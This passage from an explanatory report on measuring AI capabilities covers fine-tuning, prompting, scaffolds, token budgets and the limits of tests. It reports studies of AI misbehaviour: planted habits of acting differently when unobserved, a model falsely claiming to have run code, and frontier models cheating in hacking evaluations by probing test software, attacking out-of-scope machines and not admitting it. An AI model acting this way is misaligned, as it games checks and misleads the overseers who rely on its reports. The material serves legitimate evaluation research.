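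Their mathematics shows how eliciting can look like creating. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the software rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. With ideal training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × exp(R/β)

where R is the reward for the answer and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose right answers earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e⁵, or about 148. A model that was right 2% of the time becomes right about 75% of the time. The gain looks dramatic, but a hundred independent tries before training would probably have produced a right answer anyway. If the original chance had been one in a billion, the same training would have raised it only to about one in seven million.

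The tester should therefore try the model many times before fine-tuning it. If correct answers turn up occasionally, much of the later gain probably comes from making them more frequent. If none turn up, the model may still have the ability, which could be very rare or need a long series of unlikely steps. What the tester can find also depends on the budget, since a bigger one allows rarer behaviour to be found. Li and Liu offer accessible support as an aid to diagnosis, but there is no single agreed way to measure it.

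Another approach is to limit how much the training can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and colleagues trained only a small, randomly chosen set of a model's parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. For example, if the original model scored 20% and the fully fine-tuned one 80%, closing half the gap would bring the score to 50%.

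A hundred 32-bit parameters can hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. That is too little for most new skills, so the training probably gave the model access to something it had already learned. However, "up to half" describes the best cases, and some of the gap may come from simple problems, such as a wrong answer format, that a few parameters could correct.

### Measuring what training adds

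Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a more direct measure in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Excess description length (EDL) estimates, in bits, how much useful information a model takes from its training examples. The calculation starts from the probability p that the model gives to each correct answer. Encoding that answer takes −log₂ p bits, so an answer with a probability of 25% takes 2 bits and one with a probability of 93% takes about 0.1.

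On the first pass through the examples, the software records the cost of each answer just before the model trains on it. It adds up these costs, then subtracts what the same number of new examples would cost with the finished model:

EDL = Σᵢ [−log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ)] − n × L

Here n is the number of examples, and pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability of the correct answer yᵢ to question xᵢ after training on the previous i − 1 examples. L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The subtraction removes the loss that remains after training, leaving an estimate of how much the model learned that also applies to new questions.

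Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and both begin by guessing. The first needs one example to see what the task is. It uses 2 bits for that example and 0.1 bits for each later one. The second has to learn the subject. It uses 2 bits for each of the first 400 examples, 1 bit for each of the next 300, and 0.1 bits for each one after that. The results below use these invented numbers and assume that a new question would take as many bits as the next training example.

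| Training examples | First model: total EDL | First model: EDL per example | Second model: total EDL | Second model: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 bits | 0.19 | 0 bits | 0 |
| 500 | 1.9 bits | 0.004 | 400 bits | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 bits | 0.002 | 1,030 bits | 1.03 |
| 2,000 | 1.9 bits | 0.001 | 1,030 bits | 0.52 |

After 1,000 examples, the first model's total is 2 + 999 × 0.1 = 101.9 bits, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 leaves 1.9. The second model's total is 800 + 300 + 30 = 1,130 bits, and the same subtraction leaves 1,030. The two models had equal scores before training and equal scores after it, but the second gained over 500 times as much information from its training.

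Donoway, Joren and colleagues expect the same pattern in real training. When fine-tuning elicits an ability, total EDL is small relative to the improvement, and EDL per example falls from the start as the tester adds data. When fine-tuning teaches an ability, total EDL is large, and EDL per example may rise before it falls, because early examples help little until the model has seen enough of the subject.

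*Bits That Count*, the companion paper that reports the experiments, found these patterns in several model families and in tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. In some cases, a few bits from one example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. The researchers also taught models a related skill, such as multiplication, beforehand. A task that a model would otherwise have had to learn then looked like one that training merely elicits, and it needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information. This is stronger evidence than the patterns alone because the researchers knew which models had the relevant knowledge.

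A tester can check the measurement by shuffling the training answers at random, which should bring EDL close to zero because nothing useful remains to learn. If the model must also learn a format, such as beginning every reply with "The answer is", the quick gain from learning the format can hide slower learning of the subject, so the tester should count only the bits in the answer itself. The result also depends on the training settings, and the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning. Donoway, Joren and colleagues list experiments on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, so the same numerical thresholds may not apply to the largest commercial models.

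### Using limited training to find hidden tendencies

Limited training can also help uncover tendencies, according to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers looked for things that models already know how to do but do only in unusual circumstances. They built five pairs of models in which one model had a hidden habit, such as leaving out obvious warnings when the prompt indicated that nobody would review its replies. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the two models in each pair.

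The researchers then trained each model on examples that openly showed the habit, but updated only a fraction of its parameters. When they updated about 3–10% of them, the model with the hidden habit usually learned to show it openly much faster than its partner. When they updated all the parameters, both models learned the habit and the difference disappeared, and when they updated too few, neither model learned anything.

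The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had not. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters in a small added set of weights, the model made 64% as many false claims as when they trained the whole set. For two behaviours that the earlier search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. A similar tendency would matter to the retailer if its assistant falsely told customers that it had issued refunds.

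Testers using this method still need to know what to look for, because they must choose a behaviour and supply examples of it. Kane and colleagues also didn't compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. For now, a retailer has reason to ask what a developer has tested, but shouldn't expect every developer to have used this method.

### What to do if you can't fine-tune

Most buyers of a support assistant will have to rely on the developer's tests, and even a careful developer may not have fine-tuned the model for those tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy on testing for dangerous abilities, which says that tests should use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and should match the access that attackers are likely to have. The policy's example is fine-tuning a model if its weights will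 be released. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but if a model is available only as a service, the buyer can't tell from a statement such as "we tested the model thoroughly" whether anyone fine-tuned it. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The retailer can send its questions through the integrator, which usually has the contract with the developer. It should name the abilities it cares about, such as finding security flaws, and ask:

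- Did you fine-tune this exact model version to test for these abilities, or only prompt it? If you tested a different version, how does it differ from the one we use?
- How many training examples did you use, and did they come from experts, a stronger model or an older one?
- What were the scores before and after fine-tuning, and how many tries did the model get each time?
- If the score rose, did the untrained model ever produce correct answers? Do you think the training uncovered the ability or taught it?
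- Can other customers fine-tune this model, or download its weights?

The developer's answer about its fine-tuning examples helps the buyer interpret the scores, because poor examples can leave an ability hidden and a very large set from a stronger model can teach an ability that wasn't there. A developer may have good reasons to withhold details of tests for dangerous abilities, but it can usually say whether it fine-tuned the model and whether that changed its conclusions.

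If no answer comes, the buyer should record that and describe its own test exactly. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about the test set-up unless it also says how the testers tried to bring the ability out. "The assistant cannot find security flaws" would therefore be too strong. The retailer could write:

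> We prompted the assistant to find security flaws in 26 practice websites. It refused 19 requests and failed at the other 7. We did not fine-tune the model. On November 10 we asked the developer, through our integrator, whether it had fine-tuned the model, and we had received no answer by December 4. We do not know whether the model can find such flaws.

The numbers and dates are invented. Until an answer comes, the retailer should set the assistant's permissions as if the model might be able to find such flaws.

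## How far do weak tests understate what a model can do?

In the retailer's invented debugging test, the live assistant repaired 9 of the 70 practice programs when the tester asked a plain question, and 62 with the best set-up. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a given test and the score it would get if the test were conducted better. Here it is at least about 76 percentage points. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because a still better test may exist, but researchers can measure parts of it by changing one feature of a test and running the same model again.

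### Wording and format

Studies of older models found that trivial changes to a prompt could greatly alter a score. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone changed scores by up to 76 points. A later review, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), reports a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

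Su and colleagues changed only the character that separated the worked examples in a prompt, such as a comma or a line break. They tried 30 characters with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. For three small open-weight models, the best and worst characters gave scores 18 to 29 points apart. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?". But its average over all 30 characters was 69%, so a tester who picked one at random would have understated its best score by about 9 points on average.

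Rewording the question can matter as much. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, had a language model rewrite 1,500 test questions in about 20 ways each, and had another model check that the right answer stayed the same. They then tested eight small and medium-sized open-weight models. Mistral-7B solved 9% of a set of hard mathematics problems as originally worded, but 47% in at least one wording. The stronger Phi-4 solved 93% of a set of school mathematics problems as originally worded and 99% in at least one wording, but only 38% in every wording. Phi-4's original score was therefore close to its best, but overstated how reliably it solved the problems across wordings.

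Counting a problem as solved if any wording works gives the model about 20 chances. Someone who guessed at random among four options would almost certainly be right at least once in 20 guesses. These scores are therefore weak evidence of what a model knows, especially on multiple-choice questions.

Larger models that reason before they answer seem less sensitive to prompt wording. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, using a plain question, detailed instructions on how to reason, and an instruction to reply with one letter. Each of the six larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, scored within one point across the three prompts. Turning off the reasoning phase lowered accuracy by up to 8 points. Most of the larger models already scored 97% or more, so a better prompt could have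 raised their scores only slightly. The result also may not apply to a support assistant whose integrator has chosen a small model and turned reasoning down to get faster replies.

### Scaffolds

A well-known case of a large gap comes from InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) excluded 15 puzzles that their agents could not attempt fairly, mostly because they relied on web pages that no longer worked. With a basic scaffold that allowed ten commands per puzzle, GPT-4o solved 26 of the remaining 85 in one try and 43 within ten tries.

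The researchers, at Palisade Research, then read the logs and fixed what went wrong. They installed tools that the model had tried to use, let it see its full history, made it write down its reasoning before each command, and added a planning step. The final version solved 81 puzzles in up to five tries, with a stronger model, o1-preview, writing the plans. When GPT-4o wrote the plans too, it solved 79, up from 43 before the changes, with half as many tries. Removing any one of the improvements from the final version lowered the total by at most eight puzzles, so the gain came from many small repairs.

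Turtayev and colleagues compare their 95% with Google DeepMind's earlier 29%, but this exaggerates the effect of the scaffold because DeepMind tested a different model, Gemini 1.0. The benchmark is now too easy to distinguish between strong models. The Aggregate Digest lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 100% with one try per puzzle and a budget of 2 million tokens.

The choice of scaffold still matters with better models. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The Princeton University team that runs its leaderboard first reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 with the team's own scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, and it scored 78%, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, from December 2025. Correcting grading errors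 raised this to 95%. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists the cost with Claude Code as $87, compared with more than $150 for the runs that scored 42%.

The ranking of the two scaffolds was reversed for the older Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 51% with the Princeton team's scaffold and 42% with Claude Code. A tester therefore can't settle on one good scaffold and use it for every model. But the choice sometimes makes little difference. METR (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, with the general-purpose scaffolds it normally uses, and found no statistically significant difference in time horizon for either Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it can complete with a given chance of success. A carefully checked general-purpose scaffold may be good enough, but a tester can only find out by trying another.

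### Refusals and single tries

Refusals can produce the largest gaps between a model's test score and what it can do. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave several models the 39 hacking challenges in Cybench, three times each. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts before using any tools. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 attempts and scored 9.4%. On separate tasks that involved investigating attacks on a company rather than carrying them out, Fable 5 earned 88% of the available points and Sol 91%.

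The test ended an attempt at the first refusal, so it did not show whether a second request would have worked. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, refused only ten attempts and scored 79.5%. Luna outscored Sol mainly because it refused less often, but a buyer who saw only the scores might conclude that it was much better at hacking. This matters to anyone buying a support assistant, because integrators like small, fast models for conversation. Richpanel uses a later Luna model for this purpose.

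Giving a model only one try also lowers the score, though by less. *CWE-bench* (2026) tested eleven recent models on 250 security tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 67.1% of its tries and solved 79.2% of the tasks at least once in four tries. If it had a 67.1% chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 99% of them in four tries, so it must have nearly always failed at some.

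### Token budgets

In March 2026, UK AISI and the security company Irregular reported that the usual limits on hacking tests had become too tight for new models. For UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each organisation ran some of its private tests with much larger budgets: 50 million tokens per attempt at UK AISI and 1,000 rounds of action at Irregular. The models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models.

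At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost UK AISI only about $10 on average and never more than $60. But the total cost becomes large because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each. UK AISI warned that its own samples were too small to give precise success rates.

A larger study followed in June. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times in the same simple scaffold and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The scaffold reported whether each answer was right in five of the attempts, and only confirmed that it had saved the answer in the other five. When a model's history grew too long, the model wrote a summary and continued from that.

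The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that testers commonly use and the largest one in this study.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
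| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little because testers already use large token budgets for them. The gain was larger from a lower starting budget. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a mid-2026 summary of this research, reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The gains in mathematics and on the expert questions varied widely between models, and the mathematics set had only 12 problems.

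McFadyen and colleagues also included two sets of hacking tests that UK AISI had already run in a similar way. In the first, ten models attempted 71 puzzles with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten were still improving at that limit. In the second, five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens. No model completed all the steps with fewer than 30 million. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier UK AISI study of The Last Ones and another simulated attack, found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens.

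UK AISI also expressed its results on the hacking puzzles as time horizons, using an 80% chance of success. At the frontier, the estimated horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. These figures come from a curve fitted to the results and apply to narrow hacking tasks. Lyptus Research found a similar increase on other hacking tasks. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget went from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

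A fixed token limit understates what a model can do mainly because longer jobs take more tokens. UK AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a job that takes a person one minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also make better use of a large token budget, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may understate this year's model much more.

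### Where more tokens did not help

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and help little when it gets weak or no feedback. McFadyen and colleagues mention other possible explanations, including limits in the models' knowledge and in the AI grader that marked the answers.

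Even on HealthBench, a model could score higher by trying again. When only the best answer in each attempt counted, most of the improvement came within three submissions. Scores were lower when the first or last answer counted instead, because models sometimes found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The higher score therefore overstates what the retailer's customers, who have no grader, would get from the assistant.

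Other studies have also found limits. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models with 32 billion weights on competition mathematics, and their accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that performance levelled off at some number of tokens for every generation of models it examined. One cause may be how developers train models. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), reinforcement learning with a fixed limit on answer length improved scores near that limit but reduced what the models later gained from longer answers.

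### Why a rising score is a lower bound

A tester can record how many tokens each successful attempt took, then plot the share of attempts that succeeded within each token budget. UK AISI calls this a capability curve. It can't fall as the budget grows, because an attempt that succeeds within 1 million tokens also counts as a success at 10 million. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, some of the unfinished attempts would probably have succeeded with more tokens, and the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

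How fast scores rise with the token budget gives an idea of how much a low-budget test misses. In UK AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In UK AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. A tester who saw only the 5% might dismiss the ability, but one who also had the score at 1 million tokens would see that the score was rising.

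A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but only for that set-up. On HealthBench, nearly all attempts ended with plenty of tokens left because the model kept submitting similar answers. More tokens would not have helped, but another scaffold might have led the model to try something new.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose 100 attempts at $1 each produce 2 successes, 100 at $5 produce 20, and 100 at $20 produce 25. The cost per success is then $50, $25 and $80, so the $5 budget is the best value for someone who pays for the work. But people who use the retailer's assistant for their own programming don't pay for it, so cost gives them no reason to stop at $5. The retailer should test up to the longest conversation its product allows, and further if it wants to know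 what an intruder could do with the model.

### What a failed test can show

If every attempt fails, the tester can still estimate how high the success rate might be. As in the formula for repeated tries, n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that one try succeeds. The tester looks for the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

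Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This value is called the upper limit at 95% confidence because any higher success rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

A model that fails all 300 tries at a task could still have a true success rate of about 1%. At that rate, 10,000 tries would produce about 100 successes. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 tries with no successes, which would cost about $30,000 at UK AISI's average of $10 per long attempt.

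The approximation is poor for very small samples. The retailer's sample record lists only 7 failed attempts to find security flaws, plus 19 refusals, which don't count as attempts. By the exact formula, 7 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 35%.

The limit applies only to the method and kind of input the tester used. If a model fails all 300 plain questions, the result does not cover a user who adds worked examples or pastes in error messages. Repeating ten tasks 30 times each also gives 300 tries, but the result applies only to those ten tasks.

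The limit also applies to an average success rate. An average of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance of working, or that one wording in a hundred works every time. The second case is worse for the retailer, because anyone who finds that wording can post it online for others to use.

### Can a test ever set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart of MIRI argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that tests can establish only lower bounds on a model's abilities. A model that completes a task can clearly do it, but when a model fails, the tester has no principled way to know whether a better prompt, a new scaffold or further training would have changed the result. They point to a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in software. With a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71%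 in one try and all of them in several tries.

They add that a model might pick up a missing skill from information in its prompt. So if a model narrowly fails each part of a harmful task in testing, that doesn't show it will fail at the whole task.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is more optimistic because it has a narrower aim, which is to set an upper limit on what particular people could achieve with a particular model in a particular deployment. The developer hires testers to stand in for those people. If the testers are at least as skilled, put in at least as much work and have access to the same methods, their results are a reasonable upper limit on what those people will achieve. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone.

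The argument assumes that the model, its tools and the ways people can reach it stay fixed, or that the developer repeats the tests as they change. It also assumes that the testers deal with refusals and any deliberate underperformance, for example by fine-tuning the model or using a helpful-only version. Redwood Research calls the success of such measures "a messy empirical question" and suggests leaving a safety margin for what the testers miss.

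Barnett and Thiergart accept a similar point about misuse. They think testers could in principle assess what people can do with an existing model if the testers were better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They doubt that current tests meet this standard, and they add that attackers would be on nearly equal terms with testers if anyone could download or steal the weights. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether the assumptions hold in practice. Neither believes that a model's failure on an ordinary test shows what it could do in anyone's hands.

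The retailer can more realistically set an upper limit on what the assistant can do through the chat window than on what the underlying model can do. It knows which model, instructions and tools the assistant has, and it can test again when the integrator changes them. But anyone can use the chat window, and thousands of users who share tricks may put in far more work than two testers in a week. The people who connected Chipotle's Pepper to a programming scaffold also bypassed the chat window, so a limit based on typing into the website would not have covered what they did.

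### Tests that overstate ability

A test score is a sound lower bound on a model's ability only if the model did the task it was supposed to do. UK AISI defines cheating as any shortcut that falls outside a task's scope or breaks its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model it checked had tried to cheat in some hacking tests. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not part of the exercise, or probed the testing software for the answer. If such an attempt works and nobody notices, the model gets credit for a puzzle it didn't solve.

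UK AISI used another model to search the records for cheating, and staff also check records by hand before it publishes a score. It believes that no undetected cheating has affected its published results, but can't guarantee this. Asking the models was unreliable, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. The cheating often didn't appear in their written reasoning either. UK AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, but it expects their cheating to become harder to detect.

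Contamination can also inflate scores, because a model may have seen the test questions or answers during training. Turtayev and colleagues suspected this in InterCode-CTF and asked their agent to submit flags without solving the puzzles. It got nine right, although seven of those puzzles may have been easy. They concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, but that most of the improvement from their scaffold was real. Kassianik and colleagues took away the tools that models needed to investigate an old, public set of security records, and some models still gave many of the right answers.

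Comparing scores on old and new questions gives a rough idea of how much contamination raises scores. *CTFusion* (2026) entered agents in live hacking contests, whose puzzles were too new to be in the training data. GPT-4.1 solved an average of 7.1% of them, compared with 16.9% of an older public set. Contamination may explain only part of the difference, because the live puzzles may also have been harder. The three models tested ranked in the same order on both sets, so an old benchmark may still be useful for comparing models even if its scores are too high.

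The retailer can avoid most contamination by writing its own faulty programs and keeping them off the internet. As a check, it can tell the model what each program should do, without showing the program, and ask what the fault is. If the model is often right, the descriptions give too much away or the faults are too easy to guess. The tester should read the successful attempts as well as the failures, since a model that passes by editing the hidden tests has not shown that it can debug.

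## How can a buyer look for abilities nobody has thought to test?

Elicitation requires a named task, and in the debugging example the tester knew what to ask for. But people could ask a general-purpose model to do an endless number of things. If the retailer combined 100 subjects, 20 kinds of work and 10 languages, it would have 20,000 kinds of request, and trying each one 30 times would take 600,000 conversations. It would still miss any subject it hadn't thought of, such as Python, which a company that sells burritos has little reason to consider.

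A buyer can shorten the search by reading what others have tested, predicting abilities from known scores, having a model propose tasks, and working backwards from the harm that an ability could do. No method produces a full list of a model's abilities.

### Reading the developer's system card

A system card is a developer's description of how it tested a model and what safeguards it added. Suppose the retailer's assistant runs on GPT-6 Luna, the model that talks to customers in Richpanel's service. The card for Luna's larger relative, GPT-6 Astra, covers Luna in an appendix that OpenAI (2026) added on September 22, so older copies don't include it. On the same day, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, because it had set up the earlier test wrongly. The retailer should therefore note the date of the version it reads.

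The most useful results are those the retailer could not safely produce itself. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes tests in which the company switched off its usual safeguards to see whether Astra could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two sets of these tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5% and 30.3%. Astra might have seen some of the older flaws in training, so OpenAI also tested it on flaws from the previous three months. Luna may be weaker than Astra, but the retailer can't assume that a small model is harmless, because the earlier GPT-5.6 Luna did well on Kassianik and colleagues' hacking challenges.

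A model card can't describe how the retailer's own assistant behaves, because the integrator adds the system prompt, help pages and refund tool after the card is written. Developers also have little reason to test abilities that matter mainly to retailers, such as inferring a customer's pregnancy from past orders.

The wording of a system card can mislead a buyer who reads only the summary. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model "does not advance our capability frontier". That compares Sonnet 5 with Anthropic's strongest models, and a model weaker than those can still be very good at writing software. Anthropic (2026) describes the later Sonnet 5.5 as a faster, lower-cost model that is strongest at everyday tasks, fixing bugs, and making documents and spreadsheets. A buyer who wanted an inexpensive model for a support desk would learn from that description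 that the model can also program.

Sometimes a developer sells one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of the same model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and computer security. A company whose product runs on Fable should also look at the Mythos results, which are a better guide to what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards.

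### Predicting from known scores

A card may report dozens of scores but omit the task the buyer cares about. The reported scores still help if models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) tested this using the scores of 29 models, all from before the summer of 2023, on 27 tasks. Models that did well on one task usually did well on others, and the average correlation between two tasks was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

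A correlation of 0.56 is useful but not decisive, because differences between models on one task account for only about 31% (0.56 squared) of the differences on the other. Burnell and colleagues found that three underlying factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and the prediction of ordinary text, explained 82% of the variation in scores. They called the statistical fit "somewhat poor", as they had expected with so few models, but a second method better suited to small samples produced three similar factors. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text, so one overall score can hide a weakness or a strength.

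These results describe how models differ from one another. They suggest that a stronger model will probably be stronger at most things, but they don't show whether the retailer's model can do a particular task. To judge that, a tester needs to know how hard the task is and in what way.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, built a set of 18 scales for this, called ADeLe. Each question is rated from 0 to 5 or above on every scale. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, or one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings agreed well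 with those of five people on a sample.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models and worked out an ability score for each model on each scale. A score of 4 in logical reasoning means the model should solve about half of the questions at level 4. To stop other difficulties from distorting the result, they counted a question at level 4 in logic only if none of its other demands was above 4. A model therefore doesn't lose marks in logic for failing a question that combines easy logic with level 5 chemistry.

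The scores and the ratings use the same scale, so a tester can compare them directly. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question in the school mathematics set GSM8K requires levels 2, 1 and 0 in those abilities, and the model solved 90.5% of that set. Questions in OlymMATH Hard often require level 4 or 5, and the model solved 13.3% of them.

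For more exact predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model that uses a question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering it correctly. They scored these programs by AUROC, the probability that a program estimates a higher chance for a randomly chosen question the model got right than for one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), reports the figures for each model, and the average in this table gives more weight to the more accurate models.

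| Questions to predict | Average of 15 models | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training the program | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| From tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| From whole benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The bottom row is closest to the buyer's problem. Its score of 0.75 is good enough for deciding what to test, but not for skipping the test. On average, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by only about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the question text did equally well on familiar tasks but scored only 0.69 on new benchmarks.

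Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks. This seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. AUROC isn't the percentage of correct predictions, and the AUROC for unfamiliar material is lower.

ADeLe's predictions were least accurate when models that reason before they answer, such as o1, took new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this was partly because there were too few very hard questions, and today's models are much stronger than o1. ADeLe also covers only written questions with a clear right answer, so it can't predict whether an agent with tools could spend an hour searching the retailer's website for flaws.

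Profiling a new model is fairly cheap. At 2,000 tokens per question and an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, running all 16,108 questions would cost about $160, and training the prediction program took 4 seconds on a laptop processor. The buyer still has to think of tasks but no longer has to run them all. It could have a model rate 500 possible requests, then test only those that the assistant could probably handle and that would matter if it did.

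The ratings also show that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but Zhou and colleagues found that it mostly tests whether a model can pick out the relevant details from a long text. A high MedCalcBench score in a system card would therefore be weak evidence that the retailer's assistant could work out a dose.

### Letting a model propose the tasks

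People tend to test for abilities they already have in mind. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had a model, called the scientist, generate tasks for the model under test, called the subject. The same model can serve as both.

The process starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist sees a random sample from the archive and proposes a new kind of task. It writes a short Python program containing two examples, instructions for the subject and a way to score the answer. It checks how easily the subject solves the task and adjusts the difficulty. The scientist then compares its proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts each surviving task several times. The software records an ability if the subject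 succeeds consistently and a failure if it fails consistently.

With GPT-4o as both the scientist that invents tasks and the model that attempts them, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks for about $0.10 per task. They fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming, legal texts and creative writing. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to do three arithmetic operations in a row. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the scientist, it invented 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o in 46 groups, many of them stranger, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echo. A buyer who uses this method should therefore use at least two different models as scientists.

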